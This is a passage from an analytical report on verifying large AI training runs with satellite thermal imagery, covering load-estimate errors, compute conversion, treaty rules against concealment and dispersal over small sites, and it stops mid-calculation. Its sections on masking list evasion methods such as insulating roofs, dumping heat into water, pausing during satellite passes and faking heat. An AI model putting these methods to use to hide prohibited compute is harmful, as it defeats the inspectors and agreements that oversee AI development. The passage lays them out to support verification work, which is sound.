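Average load is well below capacity partly because chips rarely reach their rated power. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a site running training and fine-tuning jobs, and its IT load never exceeded about 73% of its rated power, even with every server in use. A threshold of 60% would identify more training sites, but a busy conventional data center comes close to that level.

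To test any such threshold, the analyst needs an estimate in megawatts, and one good image of a 200 MW site with wet towers gives an error of about 76 MW. Averaging five images helps less than it might seem to. The errors from the camera, atmosphere and weather change from night to night, and averaging reduces them from 42 MW to about 19 MW. The errors from assumed airflow, the view into the towers and the tower model stay largely the same in every image, and together they come to about 64 MW:

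√(19² + 64²) ≈ 67 MW

Five images therefore reduce the error from 38% to about 33%.

### Weather that looks like a change in load

On a night at 15°C and 70% relative humidity, air leaves the towers of the same 200 MW site at about 25°C. A week later, the load and fan speed are unchanged, but the night is at 20°C with the same relative humidity. The incoming air now carries more heat and moisture, so the exhaust leaves at about 28°C. An analyst who used the first night's weather for both images would calculate a load of about 255 MW for the second, a false increase of 28%.

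Comparing the exhaust with the surrounding air does not solve the problem, because warm air takes up more of the heat as vapour. The temperature gap shrinks from about 10 to 8°C, which makes the load seem to have fallen by a fifth. With wet towers, the analyst has to calculate the heat in the incoming and outgoing air separately for each date.

Thermal images of air-cooled sites can mislead in a similar way. If the fans speed up by 25% on a hot afternoon while the heat stays constant, the gap between exhaust and air temperature shrinks by 20%, and the site looks less busy. Hot weather can also raise the total load without any extra computing, because cooling takes more electricity. At 100 MW of IT power, a rise in PUE from 1.2 to 1.3 adds 10 MW.

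The best way to limit the shared errors is to use the site's own history. If the fan settings have not changed, these errors largely cancel when the analyst compares two dates, leaving an error of about 59 MW in the difference (42 MW from each image, combined). A fall from 200 to 80 MW would be about twice that error. A meter reading from one of the imaged dates would help even more, because the analyst could use it to correct the estimates for the others.

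A nearby warehouse can show how much the sun warmed a roof, but not how weather affects cooling towers, because it has none. A better comparison is a site with the same kind of towers and a known load, such as a power station that publishes its output. The analyst should also check optical images for new equipment, because the data center may have grown during the period being compared. In the Alibaba fleet studied in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), estimated demand rose by 39% in six months, in steps as the company added chips.

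### Could snapshots tell training from serving users?

Mughees and colleagues compare a training run's hourly average power to a large, steady industrial load. But according to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, proposes ways to smooth these swings.

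Load changes more slowly when servers run finished models for users. Vercellino and colleagues simulated this load using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure service. It rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends, but this pattern faded when the servers were busy most of the time. A heavily used server also draws about as much power for serving as for training. The laboratory's four-chip servers, rated at 3.5 kW, levelled off at about 2.8 kW once they received 25 requests a second.

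A daily rhythm would be harder for an analyst to detect in the only large production record here. Li studied 185 days of activity on 155,410 chips that handled a mix of training, serving and development. The record contained no power readings, so Li estimated power from chip use. The estimated gap between the highest and lowest hour of a day averaged only 6% of the load.

Satellites could not detect a 6% difference in load between the busy hour and the quiet hour. If the random error in one load estimate is 21%, an analyst would need about 100 images from each hour for that difference to be twice its error. If a serving site's load fell by half every night, two or three images from each hour might be enough, provided the fans did not slow down as the load fell.

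A large drop every night would be good evidence against one long, continuous training run on the whole site. It would not rule out training, because load also rose during working hours in the simulated site where staff submitted many small training jobs. A flat load is weaker evidence, because it fits training, heavily used serving and Bitcoin mining equally well.

The fast swings would be far more informative. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describe a year-long record from Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which data-center load rose and fell every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook this for a grid stability problem. The length of the cycle fits *EasyRider*'s account of training iterations, although the utility's instruments could not show what the chips were computing. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA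 Telemetry* (2026) looks for the same pattern in the routine measurements that grid operators collect. When one training job spans several campuses, power use at each campus rises and falls with the job's cycle.

The inspector would need the utility to have kept these recordings since April. The US Department of Energy notes that phasor measurement units, which utilities widely use for this purpose, detect slow oscillations well but can miss or distort fast ones. Full waveform recordings capture both but take up much more storage, so a utility may not keep months of them.

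Scher and Thiergart expect that, even with such records, it would be difficult to classify chips' work from power use when a government is trying to deceive the inspectors, though temporary access to the code could help. If continuous power readings leave room for doubt, a few thermal snapshots are unlikely to show what the chips were doing.

### From megawatts to operations

The last step is to convert power and time into computing operations. Suppose the analyst concludes that a site drew 100 MW of IT power for 90 days, all of it used by H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The calculation is the same as for the 100,000 chips in the imagined run, except that the analyst must first calculate the number of chips from the power.

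An eight-chip H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for networking and other IT equipment gives 1.45 kW, so 100 MW could power about 69,000 chips:

69,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^26

But the servers rarely draw their full rating. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published results from a commercial cluster, and found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of it. At that draw each chip needs about 1.1 kW, so a load of 100 MW corresponds to about 90,000 busy chips:

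90,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^26

The first figure suits an estimate of capacity, because builders size a site for the rated power, while the second suits an estimate of load. Together they give a range of roughly 2 to 3 × 10^26 operations, not counting any error from the images.

To include those errors, start from 2.4 × 10^26, near the middle of the range:

| Source of error | Size | Basis |
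|---|---|---|
| Average load from five thermal images | 33% | Error budget for wet towers |
| Power per chip | 14% | Rated against measured power |
| Share of peak speed | 25% | Assumes 30 to 50% instead of exactly 40% |

If these errors are independent, they combine to about 44%, or a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The range becomes 1.6 to 3.6 × 10^26.

Two further uncertainties widen the range. Even with five positive images, the site could have run only 55% of the time, which lowers the bottom of the range to about 0.9 × 10^26. Epoch AI also believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. That raises the top to about 7 × 10^26, roughly eight times the bottom.

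Even a range this wide can show whether training exceeded some limits. If all the work was training for one model, it took more than 10^25 operations and fewer than 10^27, wherever in the range the true total falls. It probably exceeded 10^26, but the analyst could not be certain.

All of this assumes that the chips were H100s, which no image shows. Newer chips might do twice as much work per watt, which would push the top of the range past 10^27. If the chips were older or weaker, the estimate would be too high. Li estimated the IT power of the Alibaba fleet at about 45 MW. An analyst who saw that load and assumed H100s at their rated power would have counted about 31,000 chips, a fifth of the real number, but would probably have overestimated the fleet's total computing power.

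Confusing two meanings of "utilisation" can double the result. Mughees and colleagues say that chips in training often approach 80% utilisation, but they probably mean the share of time the chips are busy. The 40% in the calculation is the share of theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve.

### Innocent explanations for the same heat

An operator can admit that a site was busy and still deny that the model was trained there. The most plausible alternative explanation is that the site was serving users, which can use the same chips at nearly the same power. If a site does both, as in Li's record, proof that it did some training would not show how much of the load came from training.

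Other computing is also plausible. A large conventional data center can run steadily for years on web services, scientific simulations or company databases. Cryptocurrency mines are common among the largest loads in some regions. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, has studied 32 incidents since January 2023 in which at least 100 MW of large electronic load dropped out during a grid disturbance, and that 28 of those incidents involved mines.

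Equipment tests can explain a single hot image well, because engineers run a site's machines as hard as they can before it opens. In a stress test by Vercellino and colleagues, the H100s averaged 696 W against a rating of 700 W, more than in any of the training jobs they measured. The hottest image in an archive may therefore show a test. Tests are a poor explanation for positive images spread over three months, unless optical images show that builders were still finishing one hall after another.

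The thermal images are about equally likely under most of these explanations, so by Bayes' rule they hardly change the odds between them. If the inspector thought there was a 20% chance that a busy site of this kind was training a prohibited model, that estimate should still be about 20% after ten images of warm cooling towers. CSIS accepts the same limit at Yongbyon, where analysts cannot tell from a thermal image whether a reactor is under maintenance or producing plutonium for weapons.

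Scher and Thiergart suggest a more direct check, which they call compute accounting. An operator keeps a register of what a site's chips did, and verifiers rerun part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator can then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Images could help test the register by revealing a week when the site was busy but the register lists no work.

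### Claims that a set of images can support

Outside records can narrow an estimate far more than extra images can. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's power estimates for xAI's Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The local utility gave a single figure of 300 MW for the grid supply.

Grid records can also miss electricity that a data center uses. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-center load in the eastern United States switched to backup supply after a single fault. A grid meter would have shown a large drop even where the computers kept working, so the inspector needs the output of any on-site generators as well as the utility's readings.

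The claims below are for images that the analyst has already checked against the weather and a comparison site. Each row also lists the outside record that would narrow the claim most.

| Images from a 90-day period | Strongest claim | Most useful outside record |
|---|---|---|
| One sharp optical image of finished cooling equipment | The site had roughly this much IT capacity, within a factor of 1.4 (80% confidence) | The supplier's specifications for the installed units |
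| One clear positive image | Some equipment was probably running at that moment, so a denial for that date is doubtful | The contractor's test log for that date |
| Five positives, all from mid-morning | The site ran on more than half of the mornings; the nights are unknown | Night-time meter readings |
| Five positives on separate dates and at varied hours | The site probably ran more than half the time | Hourly meter readings, including on-site generators |
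| Fourteen positives of the same kind | The site probably ran more than 80% of the time | Hourly meter readings, including on-site generators |
| Five thermal images with load estimates for wet towers | The average load at those moments, within about a third | Fan-speed logs |
| Five blanks | No sign of operation; the site may still have run | Electricity bills and generator fuel deliveries |
| Five positives with load estimates averaging 100 MW of IT power | About 1 to 7 × 10^26 operations, if the chips were H100s | Delivery records giving the type and number of chips |
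| Any number of thermal images | Nothing about whether the work was AI training | The utility's recordings of second-by-second power |

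## Masking a site that is running

Clouds and coarse pixels can hide a running data center. An operator can also hide one deliberately, for example by insulating the buildings, moving the cooling equipment out of sight, sending the heat elsewhere, or stopping the machines when a satellite is due. Each method has drawbacks, and none removes every sign that the site is running.

### What an operator can do with the heat

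An operator can move a data center's heat, spread it out or delay its release, but must eventually release it. Delaying it is the most limited option. To hold back one hour of heat from the imagined 169 MW site, the operator would have to warm about 7,300 cubic metres of water by 20°C, or about three Olympic swimming pools. Holding back a full day of heat would take 70 pools, and holding it back from March to May would take as much water as a small lake. Storing heat might therefore hide the site during a single satellite pass, but not during three months of repeated passes.

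Spreading the heat makes the warm area fainter but larger. A lake loses very roughly 30 watts per square metre for each degree of extra warmth, partly through evaporation. To release all the heat with only one degree of warming, the operator would need:

169,000,000 W ÷ 30 W per m² ≈ 5.6 million m²

That is 5.6 square kilometres of water, or about 560 Landsat thermal pixels. Sun, wind and currents can also change the temperature of open water by a degree, so an analyst might miss the warming. But the analyst would have hundreds of pixels to compare with water farther along the shore.

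### The renovated reactor at Yongbyon

The older reactor at Yongbyon is a rare public example of a facility that looked inactive while running. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that in February 2025 rust and dirt from years of neglect covered the reactor building's roof and walls. By July the building was clean. The reactor kept running throughout the work, which 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) dates to between April and August and describes as painting the walls and resealing or replacing the roof.

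The building then looked much colder in Landsat's thermal images. Bruce Songhak Chung, a South Korean satellite analyst, published these readings in two articles for Daily NK:

| Date | Reactor building | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | 22 to 23°C | Area average 19°C |
| 3 November 2025 | 3 to 4°C | Area average higher; discharged cooling water 8°C |
| 21 December 2025 | −5 to −6°C | Area −2 to −7°C; river 0 to −1°C |
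| 22 January 2026 | −14 to −15°C | Forest across the river about the same |

Other images from the same winter leave little doubt that the reactor was on. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) describes a snowy image from 5 December that shows hot water pouring from the reactor's cooling system and steam rising from its turbine building. In late January, free Sentinel-2 images showed bare stretches of riverbank where warm water had melted the snow and ice. The IAEA also assessed that the reactor had been running since October 2024. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) reports that the agency's head still counted it among the active facilities in April 2026.

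Chung's explanation is that North Korea fitted thermal cladding, a layer of insulation such as urethane foam, to the walls and roof. Cladding saves energy and reduces damp, which would be reason enough to add it to a dilapidated 1980s building. It would also make the reactor harder to monitor from space. Daily NK described the cladding in its earlier article as apparently designed to suppress detection, but left the motive open in the later one.

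The cladding is an inference, because 38 North reported paint and roof work, not foam. Insulation alone should not make a roof much colder than that of an unheated building nearby. Paler paint, which reflects more sunlight, or a metal surface that emits less infrared may explain part of the change. The comparison is also between one spring reading and three from late autumn and winter, when the sun is weaker. CSIS had already found that the thermal signal was sometimes weak while a reactor was running. If a running reactor lacked a strong signal half the time, for example, three readings in a row would lack one by chance about one time in eight, even without any change to the building.

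### Why the roof matters less than the outlet

Little of a building's waste heat leaves through its skin, so even an operator with nothing to hide may have a cold roof. Modern roof insulation lets through about 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. If a data hall of 200 by 100 metres is 15°C warmer than the outside air, its roof loses:

20,000 m² × 0.25 W per m² per degree × 15 degrees = 75,000 W

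An ordinary modern roof would let through 75 kW of heat from a building that may use 100 MW, warming the roof's outer surface by only about a quarter of a degree. A bare sheet-metal roof over the same hall might be 5°C warmer than its surroundings. Replacing an old roof with a modern one could therefore remove most of the thermal signal, whether or not the owner meant to hide the activity.

At Yongbyon, the outlet remained a good indicator after the building no longer was. In December 2024, before the renovation, 38 North reported significant ice melt and water flowing from all the reactor area's outflow points. The same kinds of signs were present a year later. Insulation cannot remove them, because the reactor has to release its heat somewhere.

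Flowing water shows only that pumps are on. The discharge from Yongbyon's newer light-water reactor stopped in August 2025 and resumed in November. 38 North took such interruptions as a sign that engineers were still testing the reactor before loading fuel. But Burkhard and Bridges report that the IAEA judged the reactor to have operated for about 70% of the year before August. Snowmelt around the outlet on 5 December was better evidence of operation, because it required heat as well as flow.

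### What remains when a data center hides its cooling

The heat outlets to watch at a data center are its cooling towers, chillers and discharge pipes. An operator can move them or change when they are warm, but some sign usually remains.

| Method | Remaining sign | Would an archive hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat sent to a river, lake or sea | Warm water or missing ice at the outlet; an intake and pipes | Often: Landsat for warmth on wide water, Sentinel-2 for missing ice |
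| Heat sent to a district heating network | Pipe trenches, storage tanks, cooling units for the summer | The construction, yes; the heat delivered, no |
| Equipment underground or indoors | Excavation, large air openings, power lines | Excavation, yes; openings only in sharp images |
| Use of an existing industrial site | New equipment; power or fuel use that its products do not explain | The equipment, yes; its share of the heat, no |
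| Pauses when satellites pass | Drops in power use that match the satellites' timetable | Possibly, in images from irregular hours; otherwise only in power records |

Cooling a data center with natural water is ordinary practice. Google's site at Hamina, Finland, uses seawater. If the imagined site returned its water 8°C warmer than it came in, it would discharge about 5 cubic metres a second. Once mixed, that discharge would warm a river carrying 50 cubic metres a second by 0.8°C, but one carrying 500 by only 0.08°C, which Landsat could not detect. The warming is therefore easiest to detect just below the outlet, before the water mixes, though on a narrow river that warm patch may be smaller than a Landsat pixel.

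District heating networks pipe hot water to many buildings, so the site's heat escapes through thousands of ordinary roofs and windows. This hides it well in winter, but demand falls in summer. If a house uses an average of 2 kilowatts of heat over the year and half a kilowatt in July, when it needs only hot water, the site's 169 MW would match the average needs of about 85,000 houses but the July needs of nearly 340,000. Unless the city is very large, the operator needs conventional cooling for the warm months, and an analyst can count the cooling units in an optical image and look for heat from them in summer. For March to May, the heating company's bills would be far more informative than any image.

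Putting the equipment underground hides the fans, but the site still needs air. To remove 169 MW with air that warms by 10°C, it would have to move about 14,000 cubic metres a second. At an air speed of 6 metres a second, that requires more than 2,300 square metres of openings. Evaporative cooling needs perhaps a quarter of that area, but it can require a supply of up to 6,000 tonnes of water a day. Building underground is also slow and expensive, and digging exposes bare soil, which Sentinel-2 routinely records.

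North Korea has shown that outdoor cooling equipment can disappear while a plant keeps running. Burkhard and Bridges note that six cooling units once stood outside the uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon. One disappeared in 2020 and the rest in 2021, and analysts do not know what replaced them. A 38 North report that year raised the possibility that the plant was not operating, but the United Nations panel later judged that it was running. Inspectors should therefore treat missing cooling equipment as a reason to ask questions, not as proof that a site has shut down.

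At an existing industrial site, the operator can admit the heat and attribute it to something else. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. A large coal plant may already send 600 MW of heat to its cooling towers, so another 169 MW would raise the total by 28%, which is within the error of most estimates from images. The operator would still have to account for the electricity, because a 169 MW load running from March to May would consume about 373,000 megawatt-hours that the plant generated but never delivered to the grid. An inspector could look for that gap by comparing fuel purchases with electricity sales.

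### Stopping when a satellite passes

Because satellite orbits are public, an operator can work out when Landsat will pass and pause a training run until it has gone. To deceive an inspector who relied on Landsat alone, an operator might pause for two hours at each of Landsat's 11 passes in 90 days. The run would lose 22 of 2,160 hours, or about 1%.

The operator loses more running time if there are more satellites to pause for, particularly if they pass at irregular hours. Pausing for about 30 ECOSTRESS recordings as well would bring the loss to nearly 4%, and the operator would not always know which passes the instrument would record. If SatVu reaches the 20 revisits a day it hopes for, a satellite will pass every 72 minutes on average, and two-hour pauses would overlap. The operator would then have to stop the run altogether or find another way to hide the heat.

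Repeated pauses also create a pattern, which the December inspector could find by comparing the utility's meter readings, if it kept them, with past orbits. Eleven sudden drops in load, eight days apart and always around 10 a.m., would have few innocent explanations. The images might contain weaker evidence of the same pattern, such as no sign of operation in five Landsat images but clear signs in most of the ECOSTRESS ones.

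### Heat without computing

An operator might also want an idle site to look busy. The usual reason would be to hide the transfer of declared chips to a secret site. Another would be to keep the site warm for months before a prohibited run, so that the run caused no visible change. A company might want to impress investors.

Electric heaters can produce the heat, and engineers already use banks of them to test new data centers. Running 100 MW of heaters from March to May would cost about $13 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. The same power could run around $2 billion worth of H100 chips, at $30,000 each. The cost of electricity would not deter a government that wanted to hide where those chips had gone.

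Faking only the thermal image might take even less power, because the camera mostly records warm surfaces. If outdoor metal loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air, keeping 5,000 square metres of it 15°C above air temperature would take only about 1.1 MW, as long as the fans were off. An analyst should therefore look for other evidence that the equipment is moving heat, such as turning fans or, in suitable weather, vapour.

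Full-scale false heat would pass those checks, and the electricity meter readings would be consistent with the images. The archive would record it just as it records real heat. Only evidence about the computing could expose it, such as a count of the chips, records of what they did, or the power swings typical of a training run.

### Honest sites that look suspicious

Low heat output can also have an innocent cause. Aleman and Garrett write that cooling towers at sites suspected of making weapons material often appear to release little heat for their size, and often run for long periods with their fans off while warm water circulates. American intelligence analysts had so little data on towers running this way that they paid for the measurements at Savannah River.

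A new data center waiting for chips could look much the same in cool weather, when a light draught is enough for cooling and the operator leaves the fans off to save electricity. The images would show large towers, no moving fans and a little warmth, but so could images of a site with a legitimate low load or a busy one that sends most of its heat elsewhere. The Savannah River model does not help much, because its estimates with the fans off were typically wrong by more than half.

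Cooling towers can handle less heat with their fans off, because a natural draught moves far less air. If an analyst can establish that every fan was off and finds no other outlet for the heat, the image supports the operator's account. The inspector can then check that account against server delivery dates and water temperature logs.

### What later concealment cannot change

An operator who insulates a roof in December cannot change a thermal image taken the previous April. Landsat's image of 25 April 2025 still shows a warm building at Yongbyon, and anyone can compare it with later images. The archive also records some forms of concealment as they happen. 38 North could date the renovation because earlier images showed the rust.

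Time can also favour the inspector because methods improve. An operator hiding a run in April has to guess what analysts will be able to extract from the images in December, or years later, and has to consider satellites whose capabilities are secret. Sidney Graybeal, a former American official who dealt with Soviet compliance, told senators in 1979 that Soviet uncertainty about US monitoring was among the best deterrents to cheating. He also listed delays, less reliable weapons and expense as drawbacks of cheating, and masking a training run would probably have similar drawbacks.

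These advantages apply mainly to concealment that begins after the activity. If the operator designed the site to look cold from the first day, the archive holds no warm image for comparison. Renovation also distorts the comparison of a site with its own past, because the new roof causes some of the difference between the April and December readings. After any change to a building's exterior, the analyst has to establish again how the site looks when it is on and off.

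### The rule against interfering with satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems when they began to limit nuclear missiles. The 1972 ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences, allowed each side to monitor the other with "national technical means", chiefly satellites. In Article XII, which the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon quotes in an essay, each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The ban did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

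The *New START Treaty*, signed in 2010, was the last treaty of this kind between the United States and Russia. Its Article X prohibits "concealment measures that impede verification", dropping the word "deliberate". It exempts shelters that protect weapons from the weather, as well as cover or concealment practices at missile bases.

These exemptions reflect a long dispute. According to a State Department report in the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), American crews working on missile silos from 1973 covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres) for ten days to four weeks at a time. The Soviet Union objected that this could be deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters were protection against bad weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

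The Soviet side also changed its behaviour. Its concealment of weapons programmes increased substantially in 1974. The United States complained, and by early 1975 the increase appeared to have ended. In 1977 American analysts saw a large net over a missile test launcher. Soviet officials denied that the rule applied, but later removed the net. Both governments raised such complaints privately in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

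In 1975 American analysts investigated whether the Soviet Union had tried to "blind" US satellites, perhaps with lasers. They concluded that the satellites had instead recorded large fires along broken natural gas pipelines.

The State Department wrote its report while the government was seeking Senate approval for a new treaty, so it had reason to present the record favourably. The record is still encouraging, because in the disputes over the shelters and the net, each side uncovered what the other wanted to see, though neither admitted a violation.

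That protection has since weakened. CSIS's *A New Era* notes that New START, including its non-interference clause, expired on 5 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that analysts might now suspect an attack if someone interfered with an early-warning satellite.

### What an AI agreement could copy

Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments like those in the nuclear treaties would make satellite monitoring of AI more effective. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already contains such commitments. Its *Article X* repeats the 1972 commitments almost word for word, but leaves out the exception for current construction practices.

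The word "deliberate" would cause trouble because, as Yongbyon shows, it is hard to prove why someone insulated a building. New START's wording doesn't depend on motive, but applied to data centers without exceptions, it might prohibit any insulated roof that made monitoring harder. A better rule might let operators insulate their buildings freely but require them to declare every heat outlet and leave it uncovered. Graybeal, who argued that precise definitions encourage the other side to design around them, would probably have advised against too much detail.

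Under New START, countries were also supposed to consider giving notice before doing something that might look suspicious. Under a similar rule, the owner of a data center would announce a new roof or cooling system in advance, and the other parties could order images before and after the work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes measures such as opening missile silo doors when a satellite passes. A data center's operator could similarly run every cooling fan at full speed at an agreed time and declare the load. A satellite image taken then would not catch cheating, because the operator would be prepared for it, but it could help calibrate the thermal estimates for other dates.

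The draft Article X adds short-notice inspections. A majority of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each one, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. In a day, an operator could stop a training run and let the towers cool, but could not remove tens of thousands of chips unnoticed, especially since the draft lets inspectors watch the site and search departing vehicles before they enter.

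Extending the satellite rule to many countries may have some precedent. Krepon lists two multilateral treaties with a non-interference clause, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. Neither offers much of a record to learn from, because Russia had already suspended its part in the first when Krepon wrote, and the second has never entered into force. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined a database of 33 treaties and found that all 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 bans on concealment were in agreements between two parties.

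The wording would also have to cover commercial satellites, which supply the sharpest thermal images a neutral inspector can get. Otherwise, a government that dazzled a SatVu camera with a laser could argue that it had interfered with a British company, not with another party's national technical means.

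## Spreading the work over many smaller sites

A developer can avoid attention without hiding its buildings or cooling fans by dividing the work among so many sites that none looks unusual. Unlike masking, dispersal does not change what a satellite records of each site. The archive may hold dozens of clear, accurate images of every building, but an analyst may have no reason to look at them.

### 500 MW in 5, 50 or 500 places

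Suppose a developer needs 500 MW. Each H100 at the hypothetical 169 MW site accounts for 1.69 kW, including cooling, so 500 MW would run about 296,000 H100s. The table divides that load equally among the sites.

| Sites | Load of each | H100s in each | Air-cooled chillers at each | Warming of one Landsat pixel | HotSat pixels covered by the cooling yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 MW | 59,000 | About 47 | Up to 4.5°C | 245 |
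| 50 | 10 MW | 5,900 | About 5 | Up to 0.45°C | 24 |
| 500 | 1 MW | 590 | 1 | Up to 0.045°C | 2 or 3 |

The chiller counts use a PUE of 1.3 and the ratio at Colossus 2, where 121 units could support 200 MW of IT power. The last two columns assume 30 square metres of cooling yard per megawatt, all of it 15°C warmer than its surroundings.

Every method in the preceding sections still works on five 100 MW sites. Sentinel-2 would record the land clearing and the roofs, a sharp image would show rows of chillers and a substation, and Landsat might well detect the heat. But the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks average 157 MW of IT power each, so these five could pass as ordinary commercial projects.

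The Federation of American Scientists' guide deals mainly with facilities of at least 50 to 100 MW, well above the 10 MW of each site here. Smaller facilities may occupy existing buildings or city blocks and lack the clear visual signs of a large campus. Five chillers beside a large shed could belong to a food warehouse or a factory, and a developer who reused an old industrial building would not need a new roof. Each site would also give off less than half the heat of the older Yongbyon reactor, whose heat often did not show up in Landsat images.

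The archives would show almost nothing useful about a 1 MW site. It could fit on a few floors of an office building with one extra cooling unit on the roof, and it would warm a Landsat pixel by less than the camera's noise. A HotSat image, if anyone had ordered one, might show the cooling unit as a warm spot, but thousands of other roofs have similar spots.

### How much a public search has found

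Epoch AI's database is probably the most complete public list of AI data centers. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI gets the total from estimates of chip sales, so it can tell roughly how much capacity is missing from the database without knowing where it is.

Coverage has improved quickly. It was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media. Some of the missing 54% would be easy to see, but the database concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. The figure therefore reflects what one small group has found so far, and a government could find more.

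However, most of the owners in this search were not hiding their sites. Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a company announcement, news report, social media post or another database, then use images to confirm and measure the site. They found some Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of a Meta data center in the same Ohio business park. A developer who announced nothing and avoided business parks full of data centers would remove most of these leads. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power.

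The gap in the list is large compared with the imagined network. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. If the list missed 54% of that stock, the missing chips would be enough for 28 networks of 296,000 chips. Even if the list covered 79%, the missing chips would be enough for 11.

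### Screening 100,000 buildings

An analyst could skip the news reports and have software check every industrial building in a country. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, and 50 house the developer's 10 MW sites. The software correctly flags 80% of the real sites, which is generous at this size, and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings:

50 × 0.8 = 40 real sites flagged

99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

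Only 40 of the 1,040 flagged buildings, or about 4%, would be real sites. False alarms dominate because real sites are so rare, which is known as the base-rate problem. The draft treaty discussed in the previous section allows 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. At that pace, inspectors would need 52 years to visit every flagged building.

A second test with the same 1% false-positive rate would leave only about 10 false alarms if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But a cold store that looks like a data center in one image will probably look like one in the next. Many false alarms would also be real data centers doing ordinary work, and no number of thermal images would rule those out.

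Smaller sites are harder to recognise, but the inspectors do not have to find all 50, because one site's network connections and delivery records could lead them to the rest. If they picked 20 of the 1,040 buildings at random, they would have a 54% chance of finding at least one real site in the first year. If the software flagged only half of the real sites, the chance would still be 39%.

The same image is far more conclusive when a site is already under suspicion. By Bayes' rule, a flag from this software multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 80. For a building picked at random, the odds rise from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 25. If an informant's account had already made the odds even, they would rise to 80 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The analyst also has time to study one suspected building properly.

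Partial information helps too, as it did when Epoch AI's researchers knew only the county of Amazon's Mississippi site. If a county has 300 large industrial buildings, a 1% false-positive rate gives three false alarms, few enough to check by hand.

### Training one model at several large sites

Spreading training over many sites would matter less if it ruined the training. Chips constantly exchange corrections as they train a model, which is easiest inside one building. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) described how Meta trained its latest models at a single site in Ohio, where fibre links hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings so that they work as one machine. Meta plans to expand the site to about a million chips.

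Other developers already connect distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) contrasts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained at many locations, with Grok 3, which xAI trained in one place. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a company manager in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting one job. Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a commercial service that presents two data centers 83 kilometres apart as one cluster, using 12 strands of existing fibre.

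These examples show that distant data centers can now share work, but splitting it among sites this large does little to hide it. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 636 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger network, which would divide a 10,000 MW training run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. Each site would process its share of every batch of examples, and the sites would then pool their corrections to the model around a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. A batch would take about five seconds, so the plan allows a quarter of a second for the exchange.

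A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring, but sending the data is harder because the hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters. Neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Still, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and exchanging data between sites would lengthen a 100-day training run by at most five days.

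Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links between sites add points of failure and building in many places means dealing with many permitting authorities. When companies do spread out, it expects sites of hundreds of megawatts or more, which are easy to see in satellite images. A developer trying to avoid detection would have to build much smaller sites.

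### Training with ordinary connections

Fifty sites of 10 MW could not all have special high-capacity links without attracting attention, so the developer would want to use ordinary ones. Suppose the model has a trillion adjustable numbers and the sites send a 16-bit correction for each. That is 16 trillion bits per exchange:

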